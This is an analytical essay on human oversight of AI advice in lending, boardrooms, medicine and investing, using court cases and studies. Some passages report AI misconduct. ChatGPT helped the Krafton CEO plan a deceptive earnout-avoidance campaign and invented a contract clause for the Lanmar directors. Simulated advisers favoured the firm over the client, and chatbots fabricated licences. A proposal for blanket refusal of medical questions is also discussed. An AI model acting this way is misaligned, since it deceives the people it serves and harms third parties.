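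In some settings, a better reply is to have people review the decisions that applicants contest. Suppose the program is right 90% of the time, but half of the refusals that applicants challenge are wrong. For those cases a is 0.5, so to improve accuracy the reviewer only needs to be more likely to override a wrong decision than a right one. The applicant may also bring new evidence, such as proof that a missed payment belongs to someone with the same name. This would not help people who don't know they could complain, or who gave up after the first refusal. It also comes too late where the harm is immediate, as it was for Uber drivers who lost their income while their accounts were suspended.

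### Influence before the sign-off

A reviewer can examine every recommendation carefully and still have little control if the AI chose which options she sees. Suppose a lender could restructure a troubled loan in five ways, and its program shows the credit committee three of them. The committee picks the best of the three without overriding anything. If one of the other two was better, the program has influenced the outcome more than a bad recommendation would have, because nothing the committee saw revealed the better option.

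Park remarks that a system that proposes the options and frames their trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. Park's experiments don't test this directly, because the models only chose between two given options or ranked a given list of stakeholders. In one two-option scenario, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either keep producing and monitor the contamination or halt production to find the source.

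Park's results do show how firmly a system can keep favouring one option. Park pushed the models towards the less cautious option, for example by warning that the firm would soon go bankrupt. In cases where it had first favoured caution, the downloadable model switched 67% of the time before its vendor's training and 9% of the time after it. A small OpenAI model switched in 25% of such cases and a small Anthropic model in 2%.

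Many people would want a system to hold firm about contaminated food. But if a manager asks a similarly rigid system for a list of options, the list may already reflect the system's preference, with no refusal or warning to alert her. She could write down her own options before consulting it, or ask another vendor's system what the list leaves out. Both take time, and she is often using the system to save time.

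Good advice can also leave people worse at the decisions that follow. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some games an AI showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others it told them only that the moment was critical, and in the rest they got no help.

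Players who saw the best move usually did better on that move, but then made more mistakes and took longer on later moves. The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect, and attribute it to players making less effort and losing their train of thought. The position may also have contributed. Players can't always see why a strong chess program's move is good, and they then have to continue a plan they didn't start. Both kinds of help were still better than none.

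The lender's committee could get into the same situation by accepting a complicated restructuring that it would never have designed. When the borrower misses a payment six months later, the committee is free to reject the program's next recommendation, but it may have no idea what to do instead. If it accepts the recommendation for that reason, an override rate would still count the acceptance as a free choice.

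Warnings without a recommended move made players slow down and play better, both at that moment and afterwards. Among experts, the warnings gave more than 70% of the benefit of being shown the move. Less experienced players gained less from them. A lender might therefore flag difficult files for its senior officers without recommending an answer, and give junior officers a recommendation. The junior officers would make better decisions at first but might be slower to acquire the judgment that makes a warning useful.

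## Can company directors rely on AI, or be replaced by it?

The board holds a company's formal authority and can vote to commit the company to a merger or a billion-dollar loan. The law lets directors take as much advice as they like, provided they still make the decision. Unlike a loan officer, who answers to the lender for accepting bad advice, directors answer mainly to shareholders and courts, usually after the damage has happened.

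In Australia, section 180(1) of the Corporations Act requires directors to use the care and diligence that a reasonable person would use as a director of a company in the same circumstances. Lawyers at Clayton Utz explain in *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) that this duty is personal and directors cannot delegate it. A director who votes as a chatbot recommended has therefore made the decision herself and can't defend it by blaming the chatbot.

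### Could an AI count as an expert?

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 141(e) of the General Corporation Law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also covers good-faith reliance on any other person, such as an outside valuer, if the directors reasonably believe that the subject is within that person's professional or expert competence and the company chose the person with reasonable care. So directors who approve a takeover because a well-chosen valuer called the price fair are usually protected even if the valuer was wrong.

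But directors can't rely on advice blindly. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company without a valuation study, after a 20-minute oral presentation by its chief executive.

An AI probably isn't an expert in this sense, because the section refers to a "person". The law treats companies as persons, so a consulting firm can qualify, but it doesn't treat programs that way. Directors can still be protected when they use AI output if, say, the finance director checks a program's forecast and presents it as her own report, because they are then relying on her. They would find it hard to show good faith if they knew she had pasted in figures she didn't understand.

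If Delaware extended the section to AI systems, its conditions for outside experts, competence and careful selection, would still make sense. A lender's board could show that an underwriting program was competent by pointing to how its past recommendations turned out, a record many human consultants can't offer. The board could show care in choosing the program by testing several on the lender's old files. A general chatbot that one director happens to have on her phone would fail the selection condition, and few people would know enough about its record on mergers to judge its competence.

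Under the Australian equivalent, section 189, courts presume that a director's reliance on an expert was reasonable, but only if she independently assessed the advice. In both jurisdictions, directors who rely on something other than an expert lose a useful defence, but whoever sues them must still prove that they breached their duty.

### AI summaries of board papers

For now, directors seem to use AI mostly to get through their reading. The first Australian judgment to discuss this was *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), in which the companies regulator, ASIC, sued former directors and executives of the casino group Star Entertainment over their handling of money-laundering risks. According to JD Supra's *The Star Decision*, the case against the non-executive directors concerned two resolutions, in 2017 and 2018, to raise the credit limits of junket operators, who bring wealthy gamblers to casinos.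 The directors argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when critical papers arrived minutes beforehand.

Justice Lee had little sympathy, because a board can and must control how much information it receives. He suggested that AI might help with the overload. The Institute of Directors' *AI in the boardroom* (2026) reports that he saw "nothing objectionable" in using it for board papers. But he was uneasy about directors privately relying on AI summaries that no board policy covered. He advised boards to discuss their use of AI openly and adopt formal rules for it.

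These remarks did not decide the case. The resolutions were years older than ChatGPT, and the court cleared all seven non-executive directors. ASIC has not appealed against that result, according to its *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026). Later courts may find Justice Lee's comments persuasive, but they don't have to follow them.

Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, said in *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026) that none of Australia's 21 largest listed companies mentioned generative AI in its published board charter. Some may still have internal policies on it. Bell also cites a 2025 survey in which only 35% of American directors said their boards had made AI part of their oversight work.

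The court ruled against both executives. It found that Paula Martin, Star's chief legal and risk officer, had failed to inform and advise the board properly about the company's largest junket operator. It also found that Matthias Bekier, the chief executive, had failed to deal properly with a report from the accounting firm KPMG that found weaknesses in Star's controls. Directors depend on what executives tell them, and the court could hold Martin responsible for what she left out.

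Suppose Star's directors had instead read an AI summary that omitted the junket operator. The program would have had no duty to tell them, and ASIC could not have asked a court to ban it from managing companies. A court would have had to ask whether the directors had read enough of the original papers to notice the omission. Maddocks, an Australian law firm, notes that no specific legal rules cover this situation. It adds that some academics think directors have a duty to use AI. They may be right, since a reasonable director might be expected to run a quick search that would have found the warning on page 400.

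### ChatGPT and the $250 million payout

Star's directors complained of too much information, whereas the head of the South Korean games company Krafton received a clear warning and didn't like it. In 2021 Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater game *Subnautica*, for $500 million. It also promised the sellers an earnout, a further payment of up to $250 million if the studio earned enough. The contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control, and let Krafton fire them only for serious wrongdoing such as fraud.

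Krafton owed $3.12 for every dollar of the studio's revenue above $69.8 million, up to a cap reached at about $150 million in revenue. Each extra dollar in that range therefore cost Krafton more than it brought in. In spring 2025, Krafton forecast an earnout of $191.8 million if a sequel came out that August.

According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's judgment in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying the earnout would make him look like a "pushover". Maria Park, the head of corporate development, told him that the new game was not in bad shape. She also warned that firing the studio's leaders would probably not free Krafton from the earnout, and could bring a lawsuit and harm its reputation. Kim then consulted ChatGPT, which also answered that the earnout would be difficult to cancel.

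He kept asking, and ChatGPT suggested setting up an internal task force. It later produced a plan for what to do if the sellers refused a deal, which included winning over the game's fans, taking control of the studio's publishing accounts and preparing material for a legal defence. Krafton followed most of the plan over the next month. It posted a message on the studio's websites falsely stating that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the sequel, and it locked the studio out of Steam, the online shop where the studio planned to release the game. On 1 July it sent all three leaders termination letters accusing them of planning to release the game too early.

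In March 2026, Vice Chancellor Will ruled that Krafton had breached the contract by firing them without valid cause and by taking control of the studio. She reinstated Gill with full authority over the studio, including the right to decide when to release the game, but did not give the founders their jobs back. She also extended the earnout period by 258 days, the length of Gill's absence. Mayer Brown lawyers Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger add in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* that the order stopped Krafton from using the studio's board to bypass Gill.

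The court never decided how much money Krafton owed, because the two sides settled in July. Outlook Respawn's *Krafton Settles Unknown Worlds Lawsuit Over Subnautica 2* (2026) reports that the settlement gave all the studio's employees a share in the bonuses and that Gill would step down. The court also didn't decide whether Kim breached any duty to Krafton, because its ruling was about a contract.

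ChatGPT was not solely to blame. Its first answer was about right, and people with professional duties helped carry out its plan. Krafton's legal department, for example, wrote a letter demanding that the founders return to their old roles. But Krafton was the principal, and Kim was only its agent. A company's lawyer owes her duties to the company, so she can refuse to help its chief executive or take her concerns to the board. ChatGPT had only Kim's account and could not report to anyone else.

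Kim also lost the privacy he could have had with a lawyer. He admitted at trial that he had deleted some of the relevant chats, but others became evidence. Stuhlmiller and Guarnera (2026), whose firm represented Krafton, cite a second case in *From Signal to ChatGPT*. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal court held that a defendant's exchanges with an AI lacked the confidentiality of talks with a lawyer. A director who asks a chatbot whether a doubtful idea is legal may therefore create evidence against herself.

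### Three owners and no lawyer

Unlike Kim, who ignored good advice, two Australian directors apparently never got any. Martin Drebber and Peter O'Connor were two of the three directors of Lanmar, a defence consulting firm with about 40 employees. Each director owned a third of the firm through a company. In early 2025 Drebber and O'Connor decided that the third director, Drew Landes, was contributing too little. *When artificial intelligence and the law collide*, by Cole and Cooper, describes how the two directors asked ChatGPT what to do about him.

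ChatGPT produced a document titled "HR problem resolution", which treated Landes as an underperforming employee. Some of its steps, such as moving business to companies that excluded Landes, could have put Drebber and O'Connor in breach of their duties as directors. *AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026) reports that ChatGPT also cited a nonexistent clause of the company's constitution.

The two men then shut Landes out over several months. They demanded control of the accounts and told the company's bankers not to speak to him. The Lawyer Mag's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm* reports that Landes told them in writing that he was a director and not staff. This corrected the mistake in ChatGPT's advice, but they carried on.

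In *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, decided in July 2026, Justice Black found that they had oppressed Landes's company as a shareholder, which in Australian law means treating it in a commercially unfair way. He accepted that they probably believed Landes was underperforming, but found their conduct unfair, largely because they excluded him without giving him a reasonable way to take his money out. He wrote that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser" on Australian company law.

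The judge rejected both sides' expert valuations of the shares, so he could not order Drebber and O'Connor to buy Landes out. Instead he appointed a receiver to sell all the shares on the open market, and the pair may lose the company they had tried to keep. Human experts can be useless too, as the valuations show, but the court could examine their methods and find the faults before anyone acted on their figures, whereas nobody had examined ChatGPT's advice.

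Cole and Cooper argue that a lawyer could have told the two men what a fair offer to Landes would look like, and that such an offer might have won them the case. They are lawyers and have an interest in this conclusion, but it follows from the judge's reasoning. A better model might also have helped. Systems have improved a great deal since early 2025, and a current one might well prompt the user to say whether Landes owned shares. A better model would probably have made less difference to Kim, who already knew the risks.

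### A seat at the table

Some boards have started to use AI in their formal proceedings. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that in April Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed firms, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Executives and directors use it to plan agendas, prepare analysis before meetings and help counter human bias. The directors keep all their votes, though whoever plans an agenda has some influence over what they vote on.

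Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a deadlock, which is usually the chair's job. The AI has given advice if a director hears its analysis and changes her mind. But if the directors agree beforehand to accept whatever it recommends, they have turned its advice into a command by Hobbes's test, and each of them is still responsible for the result.

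Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further and appointed an AI system, SKAI, to its board in September 2025. The fund's announcement, *First in the Region* (Samruk-Kazyna, 2025), called SKAI an independent director with voting rights. The fund's chief executive says SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting. According to Birchall, the country's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law. An analysis on Mondaq notes that Kazakh law allows people to challenge a board's decisions in some circumstances, so if SKAI's appointment is unlawful, the board's decisions could be open to challenge too.

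SKAI still has its seat, but official descriptions of it have become more modest. A draft share-listing document from the fund's railway company, HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, calls it an additional member "on a pilot basis" and does not mention a vote. The fund's page, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, lists it as one of eight members, but not as one of the four independent ones. Neither says that SKAI has lost its vote.

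SKAI's vote would rarely decide anything on a board with seven human directors. If everyone voted, it could matter only when the others split four to three, and then it could only produce a tie. Its independence is a bigger worry, because SKAI runs on the fund's premises and draws on the board's decisions since 2008. If the fund's managers also maintain it, they are maintaining a director that is supposed to supervise them.

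### The case for artificial directors

In *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), the legal scholar Zhaoyi Li argues that AI systems could serve as independent directors. Human independent directors are supposed to supervise managers for the shareholders, but they work part-time, get most of their information from those managers and may owe them their seats. An AI director could read all of the company's documents, and would have no friendship with the chief executive or other board seats to protect. Li thinks such directors could reduce conflicts of interest and make board quality more consistent.

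The law professor Joan Heminway sets out the details in *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (Heminway, 2026). AI directors would have voting rights but serve limited terms. They would be a minority on any board, and the law would require a certain number of human directors. Li draws on a 2014 proposal by Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson to let outside firms provide board services, a job the law reserves for individuals.

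Perhaps the best argument for the plan is that directors already use public AI tools. Heminway is not persuaded that companies should appoint AI directors, but she asks how different Li's idea is from this practice. A chatbot on one director's laptop can change a vote without the rest of the board knowing. An AI with a seat would advise the whole board, and its advice would be in the minutes, which would meet Justice Lee's complaint about private reliance. But a board could get the same benefit from an AI that advised it at meetings without having a vote, so the argument supports openness more than it supports artificial directors.

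One objection to AI directors is that a wronged shareholder would have nobody to sue. Li proposes a new legal right for shareholders to sue the AI director itself, with a court judging its output by the usual standards of care. But an AI has no money unless somebody provides it. If the company did, shareholders who won a suit on the company's behalf would only recover the company's own money. A vendor with enough capital or insurance would be a more useful defendant, which is an advantage of Bainbridge and Henderson's version.

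Li accepts that an AI can have conflicts of interest, because people with interests build it. She proposes using impartial programmers and varied sources of data, and having the board check for biased or deceptive output. She also wants AI directors to keep company secrets. These measures would help, but the managers whom the board supervises may still choose the AI's vendor, and two rival lenders might choose the same one. American antitrust law generally stops one person from sitting on the boards of competing companies. It would be odd to relax that rule for an AI, since a single program could sit on hundreds of boards.

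Sanctions are even harder to apply to an AI director. Before the Star trial, two other executives admitted breaches, and the court fined them and banned them from managing public companies, one for 18 months and the other for nine. A ban takes away a person's income, damages their reputation and warns others. If an AI director were banned, the company could install a slightly different version the next day. Li's limited terms and regular evaluations would at least let a company remove a poor AI director. Her defenders could add that correcting a program matters more than deterring it, and that a vendor who fears losing customers has a reason to correct it. That may be true of ordinary mistakes, but it is less convincing when the mistake made the customer money.

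In June, a Delaware state committee proposed a law to test companies run by AI agents (Spotlight Delaware, 2026). Its supporters argue in Fortune (2026) that giving such an agent a legal identity creates a clear target for claims. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* explains that each company would have one human or corporate member who had to keep it adequately funded, and who would lose limited liability after underfunding it or using it for fraud. This addresses the problem of an AI that can't pay by making a person or firm responsible for its funds.

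### A duty that barely changed the advice

Even with money behind it, an AI director or adviser would need to take legal duties into account before anything went wrong. A study in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Your Choice of AI Shapes Your Decisions* gives some reason to doubt that it would. The researchers asked eight leading models whether a colleague who seemed impaired while doing a responsible job should be dealt with informally or reported through official channels. They varied the profession, the level of risk, the strength of the evidence and whether there was a formal duty to report.

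The risk of physical harm had the strongest and most consistent effect on the advice. Models recommended reporting much more often in aviation and healthcare than in finance or law, even when the consequences for the organisation were equally serious. At a given level of risk, adding an explicit duty to report made no material difference. The article gives no figures, so the duty may have had a small effect.

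This could matter a good deal to a board. Money laundering rarely injures anyone in a casino, but the Star executives' breaches included failing to tell the directors about such problems. An executive who asked one of these models whether to tell the board might get advice based more on the physical danger than on her legal duty. The advice could also depend on which mode she used. A model from the French company Mistral recommended no formal reports in its standard mode, but its "thinking" mode recommended one immediately in a dangerous aviation case.

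## What does a supervising professional add to AI advice?

A doctor or lawyer who overlooks a legal duty can lose the right to practise, a penalty that an AI model doesn't face. This is one reason why so many rules require AI advice to reach clients through a licensed professional. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) notes that medical rules around the world require a licensed professional to remain responsible at all times for safety-critical decisions about patients. How well this protects patients depends on what the professional does with the advice.

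### What clients get from a professional

Suppose a program reads a patient's records and recommends a blood thinner. Her doctor chose which program to consult and has to work out what its answer means for her. He may know that she often falls, which makes bleeding more dangerous, or that she stopped taking her last prescription because she couldn't afford it. The program can use these facts only if someone has recorded them or thinks to mention them.

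The doctor also owes the patient loyalty. ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an article from an American law firm, argues that disloyalty is harder to detect from outcomes than incompetence is, since a client whose financial adviser keeps trading to earn fees can do reasonably well and still have paid too much. That is true of a single client, but a regulator could run an advice program on a thousand invented clients, a test few human advisers would complete, and count how often it picked its provider's own funds.

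If the advice does harm, the client can sue the supervising professional, and a regulator can take away the professional's licence. The professional's employer may also be liable for poor supervision, and the toolmaker for a defective product.

The threat of a lawsuit doesn't always improve the advice. In malpractice cases, American courts judge doctors mainly by what competent colleagues would do. A doctor who follows an AI's unusual recommendation is likely to be liable if it injures the patient, but she is usually safe if she sticks to the standard treatment, even when the AI's suggestion would have worked better. So she has a reason to accept the AI's advice only when it matches normal practice, which would lead her to reject some very good suggestions as well as bad ones.

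### Outcomes with and without a doctor

A doctor's questions may matter as much as her knowledge of medicine. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes a randomised study by the Oxford Internet Institute, published in 2026, in which more than 1,200 people worked through medical scenarios. When researchers gave chatbots the full details, the chatbots diagnosed 94% of cases correctly. But people who consulted chatbots themselves chose the right course of action less than half the time, no better than with a Google search. These users left out symptoms, and the chatbots didn't ask about them.

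The two figures measure different things, because someone can know the diagnosis and still not know whether to call an ambulance. The gap between them probably overstates how much was lost in the conversation. Even so, it suggests that a doctor could add a lot by finding out what is wrong and describing it properly, though chatbots could learn to do this too.

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 and which can draw on users' medical records. The service recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of emergencies. In 10 of 14 scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, it failed to show the message that directs people to crisis services. OpenAI has since released a model that it says makes 71% fewer factual errors about health, so a repeat of the test might produce better results.

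AI helped the radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial but did not, on average, help those who read chest X-rays. None of these studies compared patients who used a chatbot alone with patients whose doctor used the same chatbot, a comparison that would show what the doctor adds.

### Whom the manufacturer must warn

American product law relied on doctors to stand between manufacturers and patients long before AI. A manufacturer must normally warn users about its product's dangers, but for prescription drugs and many medical devices, it must warn the doctor instead. Lawyers call this the learned intermediary doctrine. Reed Smith's *One Headcount to Learned Intermediary Rule Them All*, a survey for lawyers who defend manufacturers, finds some version of it in every state.

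California's Supreme Court explained in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (Groban, 2024) that a doctor can weigh a treatment's risks against a particular patient's needs. Patients generally can't evaluate highly technical warnings, the court reasoned, and might endanger their lives by acting on them alone.

The manufacturer must warn doctors of any significant risk the profession doesn't already know about. The doctor must then tell the patient whatever matters to her choice. If the doctor was warned but doesn't tell her, she can sue him but not the manufacturer. If the manufacturer never warned the doctor, she can sue the manufacturer, but she has to show that a proper warning would have made a difference.

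Michelle Himes received electroconvulsive therapy 26 times for severe depression, after at least nine drugs had failed to help. She said that the device's maker hadn't warned her doctor about permanent memory loss and brain damage. Her doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment anyway, and a federal trial court ruled against her for that reason. A federal appeals court then asked the California Supreme Court for guidance. The California court said Himes could still win if her doctor would have passed on the warning and a prudent person in her position would then have refused treatment, despite his recommendation. She would also have to prove that the device had injured her. The court thus treated the patient as the person who decides and the doctor as her adviser.

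The doctrine makes little sense if no doctor weighs the risks. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc* (O'Hern, 1999), New Jersey's Supreme Court recalled a 1968 case in which a polio vaccine's manufacturer had to warn patients directly because the vaccine went to mass clinics where no doctor considered each person's case. Wyeth had promoted Norplant, a contraceptive implant, in magazines such as *Glamour* and *Cosmopolitan*. According to the women who sued, the advertisements didn't mention that removal could cause pain and scarring. The court also held that a company that makes advertising claims directly to patients can't rely entirely on having warned their doctors, even though only a doctor could implant the product. Law360's *The Learned Intermediary Renaissance* (2016) found that no other state had adopted New Jersey's exception for advertising.

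*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* explains that if a program suggests doses to doctors through a hospital's record system, the doctrine may still protect its developer from claims that it failed to warn patients. A chatbot that advises patients directly looks more like the polio vaccine, since there is no doctor for the developer to warn. The doctrine covers only warnings, so a patient could still argue that the software itself was defective, although American courts have been reluctant to treat medical software as a product.

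The doctrine also assumes that the doctor is better placed than the patient to judge the risk, and that the manufacturer can tell the doctor what he needs to know. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that these assumptions fit generative AI badly. When a model writes a fluent answer backed by invented evidence, its developer is better able to detect the failure than a busy clinician. Even with an accurate label warning that the program sometimes makes up studies, a doctor wouldn't know which of today's 40 answers cited a made-up study.

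### Software that a clinician can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices. In 2016 Congress exempted programs that support clinical decisions if they meet four conditions. The program must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as patient records and treatment guidelines. Its recommendations must go to a health professional. It must also be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the program.

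The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. This guidance, dated 29 January, replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. It recommends that developers meet the last condition by describing in plain language how they built and tested the program and what data they used. The program should also point out missing or unexpected patient information. Software for urgent decisions can't qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review.

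The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against a program that uses a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test to predict future heart trouble. The FDA would regulate the same program if it predicted a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours.

In effect, the exemption lets a clinician's review take the place of the agency's. But the exemption depends on what the developer intends the clinician to be able to do. None of the four conditions covers how many recommendations she receives in a day or how many she checks. A hospital could buy exempt software and then schedule its doctors so tightly that they never open the software's explanations.

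Software that gives recommendations to patients doesn't qualify for the exemption, and the FDA says it meets the definition of a device, but the agency chooses not to enforce its rules against many low-risk programs. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the new guidance sets no new policy for health chatbots or symptom checkers. Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) argues that the FDA should start treating products such as ChatGPT Health as devices. The legal definition depends on intended use. OpenAI says in its marketing that the service isn't meant for diagnosis, though a user who types in her symptoms may well intend to get one.

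### Investment advice without an adviser

Robo-advisers are online services that ask clients about their goals and tolerance for risk, then build and adjust a portfolio with little or no human involvement. For these services, the law puts the main duties on the firm, so those duties still apply when there is no human adviser.

*Regulating Algorithmic Accountability in Financial Advising*, Wayne Wang's post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, summarises the American rules. Investment advisers owe their clients care and loyalty throughout the relationship, while brokers must act in a customer's best interest when they recommend a security. Advisers can generally deal with a conflict of interest by disclosing it fully and getting the client's informed consent. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed making firms that use predictive software eliminate or neutralise the resulting conflicts,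 rather than just disclose them. Wang objected that the proposal would cover even an Excel spreadsheet and that the conflicts were not new. The Commission withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

The European Union also holds the firm responsible when software assesses whether an investment suits a client. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) explains that the firm may not recommend anything until it has the necessary information about the client. Under European guidance, firms should also document and test their algorithms, control changes to them and have someone inside the firm approve them. Swiss law is milder and requires a firm without the necessary information to tell the client that it can't make the assessment.

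Kurz and colleagues also ran simulations with invented clients. When the software was not given a client's future liabilities, it selected portfolios that broke the client's cash requirements in two of eight situations. When they explicitly set the software to weigh the wealth manager's interests alongside the client's, it selected a higher tier of service than was best for the client in six of the eight situations. This cost the client between €1,178 and €2,264, and the manager gained between €3,062 and €10,381. A human adviser might make the same trade-off without admitting it, whereas a reviewer can at least see written weights and object to them.

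ZwillGen worries that the duty of loyalty will in effect disappear as software replaces professionals. As a matter of law, this seems too pessimistic for regulated investment firms. The worry applies better to someone who asks a general chatbot about her pension, because the chatbot's developer ordinarily owes her no fiduciary duty.

### One adviser and 10,000 accounts

A firm might keep a human adviser but give her far too much to supervise. ZwillGen imagines one who nominally oversees 10,000 accounts that an AI manages. If she works 1,800 hours a year and does nothing else, she has 10.8 minutes a year for each account. With 100 clients, she would have 18 hours for each.

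| How often she reviews each account | Time for each review |
|---|---|
| Once a year | 10.8 minutes |
| Every three months | 2.7 minutes |
| Every month | 54 seconds |
| Every week | 12 seconds |

A supervising professional who has ten minutes a year for each client can read a one-page summary and compare the portfolio with the client's stated goals, but she doesn't have time to phone him and learn that he is about to lose his job. If the AI trades every week and she has to approve each trade, she has about 12 seconds per trade, which is barely enough to read his name and click a button.

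She could review fewer accounts more thoroughly. If each review took an hour, she could do 1,800 a year, so each client would get one about every five and a half years. The AI could instead flag unusual accounts for her. If it flagged 2% of them, she would have nine hours for each, but she would never see mistakes in accounts that the AI didn't recognise as unusual.

Random checks work well against faults that affect many clients. Suppose a software update puts unsuitable funds into 100 of 10,000 client accounts. A supervising professional who reviews 300 accounts chosen at random, at an hour each, has a 95% chance of including at least one affected account. If the fault affects only five accounts, that chance falls to about 14%.

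ZwillGen says that a professional supervising AI advice has effectively no ability to exercise judgment over any specific decision. That is about right, but she can still do useful work by testing the system as a whole, which may well protect clients better than glancing at every file. Her firm should then describe her as someone who tests the software, because most of its clients don't have an adviser who knows their affairs.

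### Blame without control

An adviser's name is on the file even if she never examined the account that lost a client's retirement savings. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this position. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even though she hardly controlled it, which protects the system and the company behind it.

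*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) criticises the "legal fiction" that AI systems only ever advise, which makes any clinician who fails to notice bad advice negligent. It argues that clinicians are very unlikely to catch most of a system's errors in daily practice, especially if their employer has told them that the system performs better than they do.

However, the doctor may not be held liable. If even the most experienced doctors would have missed the error, the patient will struggle to prove that hers was negligent. The developer may also be protected, because it warned her doctor that the system could be wrong. Under the same arrangement, then, a doctor who had no real control can be punished in one case, and an injured patient can be left with nobody to sue in another.

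*Beyond Automation*, published in October 2026, argues that product defects, failures by the organisation and professional fault should be assessed separately, so that no one escapes responsibility because others share it. For the adviser with 10,000 accounts, this would mean asking who set that number. If her firm did, it probably deserves most of the blame, though she deserves some if she knew she couldn't do the job and took the salary anyway.

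### People with no professional to ask

A supervising professional can't help someone who can't get an appointment. Barnhart's *Solidarity or Segregation?* places ChatGPT Health in an American health system with inaccessible insurance, staff shortages and "medical deserts", areas with few or no doctors. *Doctor Who?*, by the digital health investor Rock Health, reports that the share of US adults who use AI chatbots for health information doubled in a year to 32%. For users without a doctor, a chatbot is helpful if they do better with it than they would have without it, but the Oxford participants did not.

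Human advisers can also be expensive and disloyal. Feng, Li and Liu (2025), in *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation*, describe bank managers who recommend deposits that pay them high commissions and insurance agents who obscure what a policy excludes. The paper also cites a study of Canadian households in which advisers' own characteristics, such as how they liked to invest, explained more of the variation in clients' portfolios than the clients' age or risk tolerance did. Many clients therefore paid for personal advice but got the portfolio their adviser preferred.

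The advised portfolios cost about 2.5% a year, roughly 1.5 percentage points more than comparable lifecycle funds, which automatically reduce risk as the investor ages. An investor who puts in $100,000 and earns 6% a year before costs would have about $199,000 after 20 years if she paid 2.5% a year, and $265,000 if she paid 1%. To justify the higher cost, her adviser would have to be worth about $66,000 to her, perhaps by stopping her from selling everything in a crash.

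Robo-advisers usually charge a percentage of the client's assets instead of a commission, which removes one reason to push particular products. But Feng and colleagues point out that many still favour funds from the company that runs them, or earn money from how they route clients' trades. Robo-advisers also tend to deal only with investments, so a client who needs to plan her estate or her retirement may still need a human adviser.

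### Chatbots that act as doctors or lawyers

Governments have found it easiest to act when software is falsely presented as licensed. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters. According to ArentFox Schiff, the state alleges that some of these characters posed as licensed medical professionals and that the service made up a physician assistant's licence number. In a similar case involving legal work, the US Federal Trade Commission in 2025 ordered DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming without evidence that its service performed like a human lawyer.

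A chatbot that openly says it isn't a doctor raises a harder problem. In *Winters v. OpenAI*, filed in California in July 2026, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed him with a nervous-system disorder, wrote him a recovery plan and repeatedly assured him that symptoms including dizziness and groin tenderness weren't serious. In July 2025 he nearly died from a blood clot in his lungs. According to the complaint, his doctors attributed the clot to the long immobility the plan involved. He is suing over the product's design and lack of warnings, and for the unauthorised practice of medicine. He relies partly on a recent California law about AI and health-care licensing. ArentFox Schiff warns that software that diagnoses people, recommends treatment or writes personal health plans may also fall under new laws in Delaware and Tennessee.

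Winters wants the court to make ChatGPT refuse all requests for diagnosis or treatment and end the conversation in a medical emergency. A refusal might have sent him to a doctor in time. But the same rule would apply to someone whose nearest doctor is three hours away. If the chatbot ended the conversation without first telling her to call an ambulance, it could do more harm than if it kept talking. A ban on diagnosis might also take away the only advice she can get, while a rule against inventing a licence number would not harm her.

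## What makes a decision taken on AI advice legitimate?

A doctor's licence allows her to advise patients, but they remain free to ignore her. A loan committee or a government decides for people who may disagree with the outcome, so it needs legitimacy in both the moral sense (the right to decide) and the empirical sense (acceptance of that right). AI advice can affect the two in opposite ways. It might make a council's decisions fairer while making residents angrier about them, or make a bad decision seem so scientific that few people feel able to dispute it.

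### Authority as a service

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that legitimate authority serves the people subject to it. They already have reasons to do things such as pay a fair share of the cost of roads. An authority normally has a good claim to their obedience if they would act on those reasons better by accepting its directives than by relying on their own judgment. Raz called this the service conception.

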